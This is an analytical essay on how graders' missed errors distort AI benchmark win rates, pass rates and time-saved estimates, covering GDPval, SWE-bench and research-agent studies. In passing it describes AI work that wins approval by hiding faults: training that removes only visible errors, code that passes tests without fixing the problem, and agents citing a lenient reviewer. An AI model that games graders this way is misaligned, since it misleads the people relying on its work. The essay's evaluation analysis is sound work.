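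The third and fourth rows could also describe two versions of the same AI. If a new version makes serious errors just as often, but graders notice only 30% of them instead of 50%, its win rate rises from 48% to 52%. It would now appear better than the professionals, even though it is no more accurate than the old version. Training on human approval could produce this result if it mainly removes the faults people see.

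Real graders don't toss a coin when errors don't settle a comparison. Suppose they choose the AI's deliverable in 60% of those cases because they like its style, and that errors on the two sides are independent. If graders notice every error, the AI's win rate is about 46%, up from 40% with coin tosses. If they notice half, it is about 52%, up from 45%. Style adds more in the second case because missed errors leave more comparisons for it to decide.

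In GDPval's first results, Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 performed best overall and was particularly strong on aesthetics, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. Graders may have given accuracy too little weight because they missed some of Claude's errors. But clients also care about layout, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, some of which made documents hard to use.

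### What would reverse the bias

Under the formula, missed errors can lower the AI's win rate as well as raise it. In the last row of the table, graders notice more of the AI's errors than the human's, and the AI's win rate is slightly lower than it would be with perfect graders. The same may happen with clinical notes, if reviewers spot the AI's inventions more easily than the clinicians' omissions.

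It could also happen if graders recognise the AI's style and mark it down. Most people can't reliably recognise AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-presentations with 50–52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Training helps only a little. But people who use AI for writing every day identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy, so blinding may fail for the benchmark graders most familiar with AI.

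Graders who recognise who wrote each piece might also be more forgiving of the human's mistakes. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated the logic of comments with and without a fallacy. A fallacy lowered the rating by 1.47 points when the comment had no label, by 1.28 when it was labelled as written by an AI, and by only 0.42 when it was labelled as written by a human. The human label seems to have made people much less critical. In a comparison between one AI and one professional, a grader who recognises the AI's deliverable also knows which one is the human's. Labels don't always favour the human, though. The Greek teachers who saw a mark that was too harsh stayed closer to it when they thought an AI had given it.

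### Has anyone measured unequal detection?

No published study appears to have directly measured whether experts who grade professional work catch errors at different rates in AI and human deliverables. Researchers would need to know which errors were in each deliverable, then have the same blind graders review both kinds. Planting identical errors in both would show whether style and layout affect detection, but not whether AI systems and people make different kinds of error. For that, the researchers would also have to find the errors that occurred naturally, using a more thorough method.

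In the closest test, Chen and Shu (2023, *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*) recruited ten people online and asked them to judge whether news items were factual from reading alone. The readers spotted 40.7% of the false items written by people and a similar share, 38.4%, of the false stories ChatGPT had paraphrased from the same collection. When the researchers told ChatGPT to make the stories more convincing, in a serious and calm style, the figure fell to 24.2%, and nine of the ten readers did worse than on the human-written items.

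If graders noticed 40.7% of the human's errors and 24.2% of the AI's in the example above, the AI's win rate would be 49%, compared with 46% if they noticed 40.7% of the errors in both. But Chen and Shu's readers were not experts and could not check anything, and the model is now several generations old. The result is better evidence that a persuasive style can hide errors than that AI work is harder to check in general. The readers spotted only 9.6% of the news that ChatGPT had made up from scratch, but this rate isn't directly comparable with the others because those stories contained different falsehoods, often invented names, dates and figures.

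*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) found missed errors on both sides of a comparison. About 54% of evaluators preferred a human-written piece to an AI-written one, and about 25% preferred the AI's. Those who thought the AI's piece was at least as good mistook its fabricated evidence for real data, while those who preferred the human's piece mistook its weak and partly irrelevant reasoning for sound logic. The missed errors may have decided the preferences, or evaluators may have been less critical of a piece because they liked it. The study used only one piece of each kind, so it can't show whose errors are generally harder to see.

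Counting the errors that graders report doesn't answer the question either. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and gave the AI's the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. They reported 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries. One summary said that a diabetes drug had been increased because the patient's condition was getting worse, but a rater found from the full record that it was increased because the patient had tolerated the starting dose. Like GDPval's breakdown of failures, the count of 11 includes only the errors that raters noticed, and a count for the clinicians' summaries would also omit any errors that raters missed.

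### Correcting accept-or-reject scores

Researchers can correct an accept-or-reject score if they know how accurate the graders are. Let *Se* be the share of sound work that graders pass, and *Sp* the share of flawed work that they reject. *Sp* is therefore the catch rate, and 1 − *Se* is the false alarm rate. For the share passed instead of the share rejected, the earlier equation becomes

observed share = true share × *Se* + (1 − true share) × (1 − *Sp*)

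Solving this for the true share of sound work gives

true share = (observed share + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for AI graders and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The formula applies to any grader. The earlier reviewer passed 70 out of 100 deliverables, with a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The true share of good deliverables is therefore (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.60 − 1), or 60%, so the pass rate overstates quality by ten percentage points.

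Pass rates can also make work look worse than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw score is too high when little of the work is sound and too low when nearly all of it is. The raw score is correct when the share of sound work is (1 − *Sp*) ÷ (2 − *Se* − *Sp*), which is 80% for this reviewer. Above that share, the sound deliverables the reviewer rejects outnumber the flawed ones they accept.

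The formula becomes unstable when graders are weak. Its denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, measures how much more often graders pass sound work than flawed work. If they pass both equally often, the denominator is zero and the verdicts contain no information. As it gets close to zero, a small mistake in the catch rate makes a large difference to the answer. The next table applies the formula to a 70% pass rate, assuming a false alarm rate of 10%:

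| Measured catch rate | True share if the catch rate is really 10 points lower | True share if the measurement is right | True share if it is really 10 points higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 44% | 17% | 41% | 55% |
| 33% | Below zero | 13% | 39% |

An error of ten points in the catch rate is quite likely, because when the rate is near 50%, even a test on 100 flawed deliverables has a margin of error of about ten points either way. With that error, EduPanel's catch rate of 44% and the same 70% pass rate could mean that anything from about a sixth to more than half of the work is sound. The result in the last row is impossible because graders who catch only 23% of flawed work would pass at least 77% of all work, so they could hardly have produced a 70% pass rate.

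When graders are accurate, the correction may change little. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge's *Se* was 87.1% and its *Sp* was 96.8%. The correction moved a figure of around 20% by less than one percentage point. It would matter more for rarer matches, lowering a raw figure of 5% to about 2%.

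At the other extreme, *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that recognised only about a fifth of the fault patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. It concludes that a flagged rate near zero is no guide to the true rate. This holds if the judge never recognises a certain kind of fault, because it will then report zero however often that fault occurs. The conclusion would be too strong if the judge had a one in five chance of catching each fault, since it would then flag some of them if there were many.

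Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on win rates, using Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers from two AI models. For a win rate, *Se* is how often the grader picks the model when it deserves to win, and *Sp* is how often the grader picks the opponent when the model deserves to lose. The researchers treated people's votes as correct and used a tenth of them to estimate an AI judge's accuracy. For all six models studied, the correction brought the judge's win rates closer to those based on people's votes. But the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate a model that wins 45% of the time from one that wins 55%.

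Correcting for human graders' errors is harder because their votes can't serve as the answer key and their accuracy may change with the work. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of sound work changes, provided the judge's error rates on sound and flawed work stay the same. That assumption may be reasonable for an AI judge with fixed instructions, but less so for people, who may miss more errors when errors are rare.

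### GDPval's win rates

GDPval's published scores rose quickly from 2025 to 2026. In the original paper, Patwardhan and colleagues report win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o and 39.0% for GPT-5, counting a win when the grader judged the model's deliverable better than the expert's. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 was winning or tying 70.9%, according to Fortune (2025).

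The latest published scores against professionals appear to be those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), from April:

| Model | Wins or ties |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The announcement doesn't say whether human experts or an automated grader judged these comparisons. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reported scores on GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That version uses Elo ratings, which compare AI models with each other rather than with professionals. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, have no GDPval score. The strongest models of late 2026 therefore have no comparable figure.

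Random mistakes would have made the early 2025 models look better, since those models lost most comparisons, and would make the 2026 models, which win most of theirs, look worse. If verdicts were right only 80% of the time, with mistakes equally likely in both directions and no ties, the highest possible score would be 80%. A model scored 84.9%, so either the graders were more accurate than that, or ties or one-sided mistakes raised the score.

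Epoch AI lists wins alone and wins plus ties as separate measures, and missed errors affect them differently. A grader who finds nothing wrong with either deliverable may call a tie, which counts in the AI's favour if ties are added to wins. Suppose the graders in the earlier example called a tie whenever the errors they noticed didn't decide the comparison. If they noticed every error, the AI's deliverable would be the only one with a noticed error in 32% of comparisons, so it would win or tie 68%. If they noticed half, it would win or tie 82%. Missed errors therefore push this measure towards 100% rather than 50%. Experts probably don't call ties that readily, but a score of 84.9% may include many ties.

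### The second grading of GPT-5's losses

Other experts rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. They judged the work unfit for use or worse in about 29% of ratings, and favoured GPT-5 after all in 23%. The 29% includes the roughly 3% of ratings in which they judged the work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis.

OpenAI had only GPT-5's losses regraded, so the new grades could raise its win rate but not lower it. If GPT-5 had won 40 out of 100 comparisons, reversing 23% of its 60 losses would raise its win rate to 54%. If the new graders had also reversed 23% of its wins, the rate would have been about 45%. Even 45% wouldn't necessarily be more accurate than the original 40%, because the second grader can be wrong too.

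Regrading only the losses also leaves out the deliverables where missed errors are most likely to have changed the result. The AI tends to lose when a grader notices an error, but it can still win if the grader misses it. In the earlier example where graders notice half of all errors, the AI wins 45 out of 100 comparisons, and 11 of those wins contain a serious error that the grader missed. Regrading the 55 losses wouldn't find any of those errors. OpenAI also didn't have the professionals' deliverables rated for severity, so there is no human figure to compare with the 3%.

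By a rough calculation, counting missed errors might cut GPT-5.5's score from 84.9% to between 72% and 80%. The model lost 15.1% of its comparisons. If 29% of the losing deliverables were unfit for use, as with GPT-5, graders noticed serious faults in about 4.4% of all its deliverables. If graders catch 25% to 45% of such faults, as many reviewers do with planted errors, they missed serious faults in another 5% to 13%. This estimate assumes all of those would become losses, and the drop would be smaller if the professionals' work also had unnoticed errors. The AI would still lead after a drop of this size, but graders may catch far fewer than 25% of the subtlest errors. Regrading the wins would give a better estimate than using catch rates from other studies.

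## What do closer checks find in work that had passed?

Besides planting errors, researchers can recheck accepted work for errors that graders missed, but few appear to have done this with AI work. In most published rechecks, the first check was automatic, such as a set of software tests, and people did the second. These rechecks show how much a score can change under a stricter standard, but they measure what the tests missed rather than what people missed. Where people did the first check, the work was usually human-made.

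### Code that had passed its tests

Programming benchmarks usually grade code by running it. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, has 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task by itself) writes a change to the project's code. The change is accepted if it passes a set of automatic tests. In a real project, it would also have to satisfy a maintainer, one of the developers who decide what to add to the code.

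Researchers asked four active maintainers from three of these projects whether they would accept such changes. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, of which 265 had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The researchers didn't tell them who had written each change.

About half of the AI changes that had passed the tests were not good enough to accept, after adjusting for how strict the maintainers were. Across all the tasks, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower on average when judged by maintainer approval instead of the tests.

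The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although other reviewers had previously approved all of them. The researchers therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and divided the AI's acceptance rates by it. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50% (0.34 ÷ 0.68). Without the adjustment, the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 35 points.

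This is a special case of the formula for correcting accept-or-reject scores, with *Se* at 68% and *Sp* at 100%. It assumes that all the human-written changes were sound and that maintainers never accept a flawed one. If they caught only 80% of flawed changes, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that about 29% of the changes were sound, not 50%:

(0.34 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.68 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.29

The adjustment could also be too small. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written changes and accepted them for that reason, which would make 68% too high.

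The maintainers rejected changes mainly because they didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or were badly written, for example by being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases in which its change passed without fixing the problem. When later Claude models failed, it was more often because of code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than the Claude models'.

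Some of the quality complaints may have been matters of taste, so the researchers also asked how close each change was to being acceptable. About 85% of the human-written changes were at least 80% of the way to acceptable. Even when the researchers counted any change above that mark as a pass, the AI models scored only about half as well as the tests had suggested, so fussiness over final details doesn't explain most of the gap.

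The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. The researchers therefore don't claim that the agents couldn't meet the standard. The models are also several generations old, so the gap may be different today.

### Tests that reject good work

Automatic tests can also fail work that a person would accept. The same maintainers looked at 31 AI changes that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one problem. With so few cases, the true rate could be close to 20%.

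OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes many more faulty tests in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had previously recommended. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the AI's analysis. They judged 249 tasks, or 34% of the 731, to be broken. A separate review, in which AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, found 200, or 27%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so both figures leave out any faults it missed.

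The faults can raise or lower scores. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, so they rejected code that worked. Others checked too little of the requested feature and passed incomplete code. Suppose a model passes 60 out of 100 tasks, but 15 of its failures were valid solutions and 5 of its passes were incomplete. A careful grader would raise its score to 70. If 5 of the failures were valid and 15 of the passes were incomplete, the grader would lower it to 50.

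The best published score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70%, so the top model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. It may have guessed the unstated requirements, or its code may have been incomplete in ways that the tests didn't check. The score alone doesn't show which. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

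### AI work held to an employee's standard

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round of Epoch AI's tests against its employee standard. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to research on AI data centres. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee would get. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

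The results test how well benchmark scores predict whether an employer could use the work. They aren't evidence of missed errors, because nobody had accepted the work beforehand. In November's round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched what Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

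When a model scores 65%, a person may still have to do more than 35% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier items. In the first round, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. A person also has to find the items the model got wrong before fixing them.

Another problem is that a deliverable often needs to meet every important item at once. Suppose a rubric has 20 essential items, and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others:

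| Average share of items met | Chance of meeting all 20 |
| --- | --- |
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that is good at a task tends to meet many rubric items together, so real items aren't independent and the actual rise would be less abrupt. But the example helps explain why rubric scores can improve for a long time while hardly any work is usable, and why usable work might then become common quite quickly.

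Epoch's choice of tasks also makes AI more likely to fall short on all of them, because it excludes a task that AI could usually do. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

Human graders can also give the same model very different scores on different benchmarks. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators judged its work at least as good as the freelancer's in only 6.3% of projects, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The highest score on that index was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5.

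Both benchmarks compare the AI's deliverable with a professional's, so the definition of success explains little of the difference. The tasks probably explain much of it, because the Remote Labor Index includes 3D design, architecture and animation. Stricter graders could also have contributed. To find out how much, researchers would have to give the same deliverables to both groups of graders.

### Research judged by people who had studied the question

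A grader who has already spent months on a problem can notice weaknesses that a reviewer with a few hours might miss. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used such graders to test whether AI agents could do original research. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One paper was about controlling the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer match what a model was built to handle.

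The researchers gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to write a paper, $3,000 of access to the model and extra computing power for experiments. The agents searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing set-ups and produced finished documents without help. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1.

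The main faults were in the reasoning and the choice of experiments. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signals were useful. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap". Someone who checked only that the code ran and the numbers matched the results would have missed the mistake.

For the first check, the agents could send drafts to several AI reviewers. The most lenient reviewer recommended accepting early versions, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The other AI reviewers were much more critical. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, but it listed serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important.

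Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two bad papers can't show whether the critical AI reviewers were accurate. The reviewers may have recognised the flaws, or they may reject almost every paper.

The human verdicts could be biased too. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already chosen their own approaches to the questions, and were co-authors of the study that reported the results. They might have been kinder to a human colleague who tried something different. But bias alone doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Both papers broke the conference's page limit and contained flaws that other experts could check. When the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

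### Second opinions on work that people had accepted

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers to test how often they would reverse each other's decisions. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. These figures are consistent if each committee accepts about 25 out of 100 papers. Of the 25 papers they disagree on, the first committee would have accepted 12 or 13, which is about half of all the papers it accepted.

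Maintainers in the experiment rejected 32% of the human-written code changes, all of which reviewers had accepted. Because the sample had only 47 changes, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 45%.

For AI work, the closest evidence comes from the Open Proof Corpus, the collection of AI-written proofs that former mathematics competitors graded. Two judges disagreed on 9.6% of the proofs they both saw. The first judge would be the one who accepted in about half of those cases, so about 4.8% of the proofs both judges saw would be accepted by the first and rejected by the second. Judges accepted about 43% of all proofs, so a second judge would have rejected roughly 11% of the proofs that the first accepted (4.8 ÷ 43).

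| Work that people had accepted | Who checked it again | Share rejected the second time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research papers at NeurIPS | Another committee | About 50% |
| Human-written code changes | A maintainer of the same project | 32% |
| AI-written proofs | Another expert judge | About 11% |

These percentages don't measure missed errors equally well. About half of the variation in NeurIPS review scores was subjective, and many of the rejected code changes needed only small improvements. On average, the maintainers rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable. But most of the disagreements about proofs arose because one judge had overlooked an error. The figure for proofs, though the lowest in the table, is therefore the best evidence that people had missed errors.

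The second judge used the same method as the first, so the 11% leaves out errors that both missed. Nobody appears to have counted how often experts accept an AI's solution to a research problem and later find that it is wrong. Without that count, a handful of reversals would be hard to interpret, because they could come from ten accepted proofs or from thousands.

Counting only successes creates a similar problem for AI-written papers. Kirgis and colleagues describe an experiment in which three papers by AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system, were reviewed for a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The developers disclosed how many papers they submitted, but others might not. If reviewers have a one in five chance of accepting a poor paper, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A published acceptance would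 therefore be weak evidence that the system usually does good research.

### Errors in published papers

Papers written by people also contain many mistakes after expert review. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an automatic checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from NeurIPS and two other leading venues for AI research. They limited it to verifiable mistakes, such as a wrong formula, a miscalculated table or a false step in a proof, and excluded matters of judgement such as writing quality and the importance of the topic.

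The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. The researchers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. They may have been too willing to agree, because they were checking their own system's output and knew what it had flagged. The 316 came only from papers in which the checker had found something potentially serious, and the researchers didn't recheck most of the other flagged mistakes.

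The checker also missed mistakes. The researchers planted 90 of them in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% on average over three runs. If its accuracy was the same on the other papers, they contained about 6.5 mistakes each:

4.66 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5

This is only a rough estimate, because genuine mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones. It also doesn't measure how serious the genuine mistakes were. Most were minor, such as a slip in notation or a reference to the wrong table.

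Other mistakes could change how a reader understood the work. One paper said that a dataset had 30 million pairs of examples, when it had about 0.3 million. Another paper's proof had a gap because it drew a conclusion about whole networks from a fact that applied only to a summary of their contents. The checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they were published. Of the 76 confirmed mistakes that the checker labelled substantive, the researchers gave 62 the same label.

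The average number of mistakes flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the increase, because Bianchi and colleagues also found an increase when they checked only the first ten pages.

Peer reviewers didn't necessarily overlook all these mistakes. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's main arguments, not to verify every line. Reviewers may have noticed some mistakes that the authors failed to correct, and authors may have introduced others while revising. The published versions also exclude any mistakes that reviewers caught and authors fixed. To measure the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, researchers would have to find the mistakes in the submitted versions and check which ones the reviews mentioned.

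## How do missed errors change an estimate of time saved?

A missed error usually makes the estimate of time saved by an AI system too high, though it may leave the system's win rate unchanged. Someone who accepts a flawed deliverable stops working on it, and few studies record the hours that somebody else later spends dealing with the flaw.

Even without missed errors, estimates of time saved vary widely. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the announcement of GDPval, reported that AI models were roughly 100 times as fast as experts. OpenAI acknowledged that this figure counts only the time the model runs and leaves out human oversight. When Patwardhan and colleagues included the time a person spends reviewing the work and redoing whatever fails, GPT-5's speed advantage fell from 90-fold to 1.12-fold, which is small enough for missed errors to erase.

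### GDPval's calculation

In the simplest version, a professional asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result falls below their quality bar. The average time per task is

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the review time, *H* is the time a professional needs without AI, and *w* is the chance that the model's work is good enough. On GDPval's 220 public tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes (404 ÷ 90), and its *w* was 39%, so

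4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is 44 minutes less than 404, and 404 ÷ 360 gives the 1.12-fold speed-up. The published results for four OpenAI models, from oldest to newest in ability, were:

| Model | Win rate | Model's time alone | One try | Repeated tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327-fold | 0.87-fold | 0.46-fold |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.06-fold |
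| o3 | 35.2% | 161-fold | 1.08-fold | 1.28-fold |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90-fold | 1.12-fold | 1.39-fold |

A figure below 1 means using the model is slower than working without it. With GPT-4o, the professional spends nearly two hours reviewing each deliverable and then redoes seven out of eight. Because the review takes time whether or not the work is usable, a model has to succeed on a little over a quarter of tasks to save any time.

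The cost formula is the same as the time formula, with dollars in place of minutes. An average task costs $361 in professional wages and $86 to review. At those rates, using GPT-5 is 1.18 times cheaper with one try and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated tries. These figures use median wages, which probably understate what these experienced professionals charge.

The inputs are too rough to support two decimal places. Software recorded the review times, but the experts reported their own working times, which other professionals then checked. If the tasks really took 340 minutes, GPT-5's speed-up would be 1.06-fold. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would make the speed-up about 1.24-fold.

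Using averages also hides the fact that the models won most often on the shortest tasks, where a success saves the least time. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and the model succeeds on 50% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it succeeds on 28%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the speed-up is only 1.03-fold.

### A win rate in place of a pass rate

In the formula, *w* should be the chance that a professional would accept the model's work, but GDPval measured the win rate, which is how often graders preferred that work to a human's. Any bias in the win rate therefore carries over to *w*, and the win rate can differ from the chance of acceptance even when the graders make no mistakes.

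GPT-5's 39% probably includes ties, although the paper defines *w* as the share of deliverables rated better than the human's. The results table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives GPT-5 38.8% for wins and ties together and 35.5% for clear wins. With 35.5%, the speed-up would be 1.08-fold.

The bigger problem is that many losing deliverables were usable. The second set of expert ratings suggests that only about 29% of GPT-5's losing deliverables were unfit for use. If that is right, and every winning deliverable was usable, then a client could use about 82% of its work. Putting 82% into the formula gives a 2.2-fold speed-up, about twice the published 1.12-fold.

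*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates a range of speed-ups instead of choosing a bar. If every deliverable that loses needs a full redo, the speed-up is the published 1.12-fold. If fixing a failed draft takes no time, the professional spends only the 113.5 minutes of model and review time, and the speed-up is 3.56-fold. Review time alone therefore keeps GPT-5 far below 90-fold in this workflow. Lijo notes that the calculation also assumes the review is perfect.

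### Adding the later cost

To allow for imperfect review, the formula needs one more term:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H* + *x* × *L*

Here *x* is the share of all deliverables that reviewers wrongly accept, and *L* is the time later lost to each one. Nobody has measured either for GDPval, so the calculations below are illustrations, not estimates of what happens in real workplaces.

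Suppose each wrongly accepted deliverable eventually needs a full redo, so *L* is 404 minutes. GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task before counting these redos, and 44 is about 11% of 404. The saving therefore disappears once reviewers wrongly accept about 11% of all deliverables. Reviewers accept 39% of deliverables, so that is about 28% of the accepted work.

To stay below that level, reviewers would have to catch more than about 85% of flawed deliverables. This assumes that they never reject sound work, so the 61 deliverables they reject out of 100 are all flawed. If they catch 85%, there were about 72 flawed deliverables (61 ÷ 0.85) and they accepted 11, which leaves almost no time saved. If they catch 70%, there were about 87 and they accepted 26. The average time then rises to about 466 minutes, and work with AI proceeds at 0.87 times the speed of doing it by hand.

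Reviewers in most planted-error experiments caught much less than 85%, but their catch rates don't fit this example. Reviewers who catch 45% of flawed work and never reject sound work would reject at most 45 of 100 deliverables, even if all were flawed. GDPval's graders marked down 61, so either some of those losses reflected preference or the graders caught far more than reviewers usually do. The second set of ratings strongly suggests preference. A small measured saving that depends on an 85% catch rate is fragile, but the more basic problem is that the 61% figure is a poor count of flawed work.

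### When more of the work passes

Later models score much higher, and OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. If *w* is a round 80% and everything else is unchanged, the expected time is about 194 minutes. That is a 2.1-fold speed-up, and it saves 210 minutes per task instead of 44.

That leaves far more room for missed errors. In general, the saving disappears when the flawed share of accepted work reaches

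(*w* × *H* − *M* − *R*) ÷ (*w* × *L*)

If each error takes one full redo to fix, the limit is 65% when *w* is 80%, compared with 28% when *w* is 39%. If each error takes as much time as five redos, or about 34 hours, the 65% limit falls to 13%. An error can easily take that long to fix when other people have already acted on the work. For the retailer with the wrong base year, redoing the forecast would be the smaller part of the loss, because the shop has already ordered too little stock.

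The next table gives the speed-up for different catch rates, again assuming no false alarms:

| Flawed deliverables caught | 39% accepted, error costs one redo | 80% accepted, error costs one redo | 80% accepted, error costs five redos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.12-fold | 2.08-fold | 2.08-fold |
| 85% | 1.00-fold | 1.94-fold | 1.52-fold |
| 70% | 0.87-fold | 1.76-fold | 1.10-fold |
| 45% | Impossible | 1.38-fold | 0.59-fold |
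| 33% | Impossible | 1.13-fold | 0.40-fold |

If reviewers accept 80% of the AI's work and missed errors waste little time, AI still saves time even when reviewers miss two thirds of the flawed work. If missed errors waste a lot of time instead, reviewers have to catch about 66% of the flawed work to break even. So with better models, missed errors change an estimate of time saved less, except where each error wastes a lot of time. But a higher acceptance rate helps only if it comes from better work. Reviewers who become less careful also accept more, and the original formula would count that as time saved.

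The 80% example slightly favors newer models in two ways. GPT-5.5's score includes ties, which can make a large difference. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons but clearly won only 49.8%. The newer models may also take longer to run. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 was more than 11 times as fast as professionals, which would allow up to about 37 minutes per task. At 37 minutes per task, GPT-5.2's speed-up would be about 1.5-fold if ties count as acceptable work and under 1.2-fold if they don't. The speed-up in the 80% example would fall from 2.1-fold to 1.8-fold.

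### Trying again until something passes

Patwardhan and colleagues' highest figure for GPT-5, 1.39-fold, comes from a workflow in which the professional rejects a deliverable and asks the model for another. If they keep going until one passes, they need 1 ÷ *w* attempts on average, so the expected time is

(*M* + *R*) ÷ *w* = 113.5 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes

Repeated tries save time in this calculation because another round of review takes much less time than doing the task by hand. But they also give flawed work more chances to be accepted. Suppose there are 100 tasks and reviewers catch 85% of flawed deliverables. In the first round they accept 11 flawed deliverables and reject 61. The AI tries those 61 tasks again, and the reviewers accept nearly 7 more flawed deliverables. If this continues until every task has an accepted deliverable, about 28 of the 100 are flawed. If the reviewers had stopped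 after one try and done the remaining tasks by hand without mistakes, only 11 would have been flawed.

Redoing each of those 28 flawed deliverables once adds about 112 minutes to the average task, which cancels the whole saving. The result is the same with one try, because each attempt has the same expected gain or loss and repeating it only multiplies that amount. If reviewers catch only 70% of flawed work, one try is 0.87 times as fast as working by hand, and trying until something passes is 0.72 times as fast. About two thirds of the final deliverables would then be flawed.

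The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which could understate or overstate the time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues note that a professional would probably adjust the request after seeing what went wrong, and would get faster at reviewing the same task. Both would raise the speedup above 1.39-fold. But a task that the model fails once is probably one of the harder ones, so it is more likely to fail again. Suppose 63% of attempts pass on half the tasks and 15% on the other half, which still averages 39%. Retrying until an attempt passes then takes 468 minutes on average, which is slower than working by hand.

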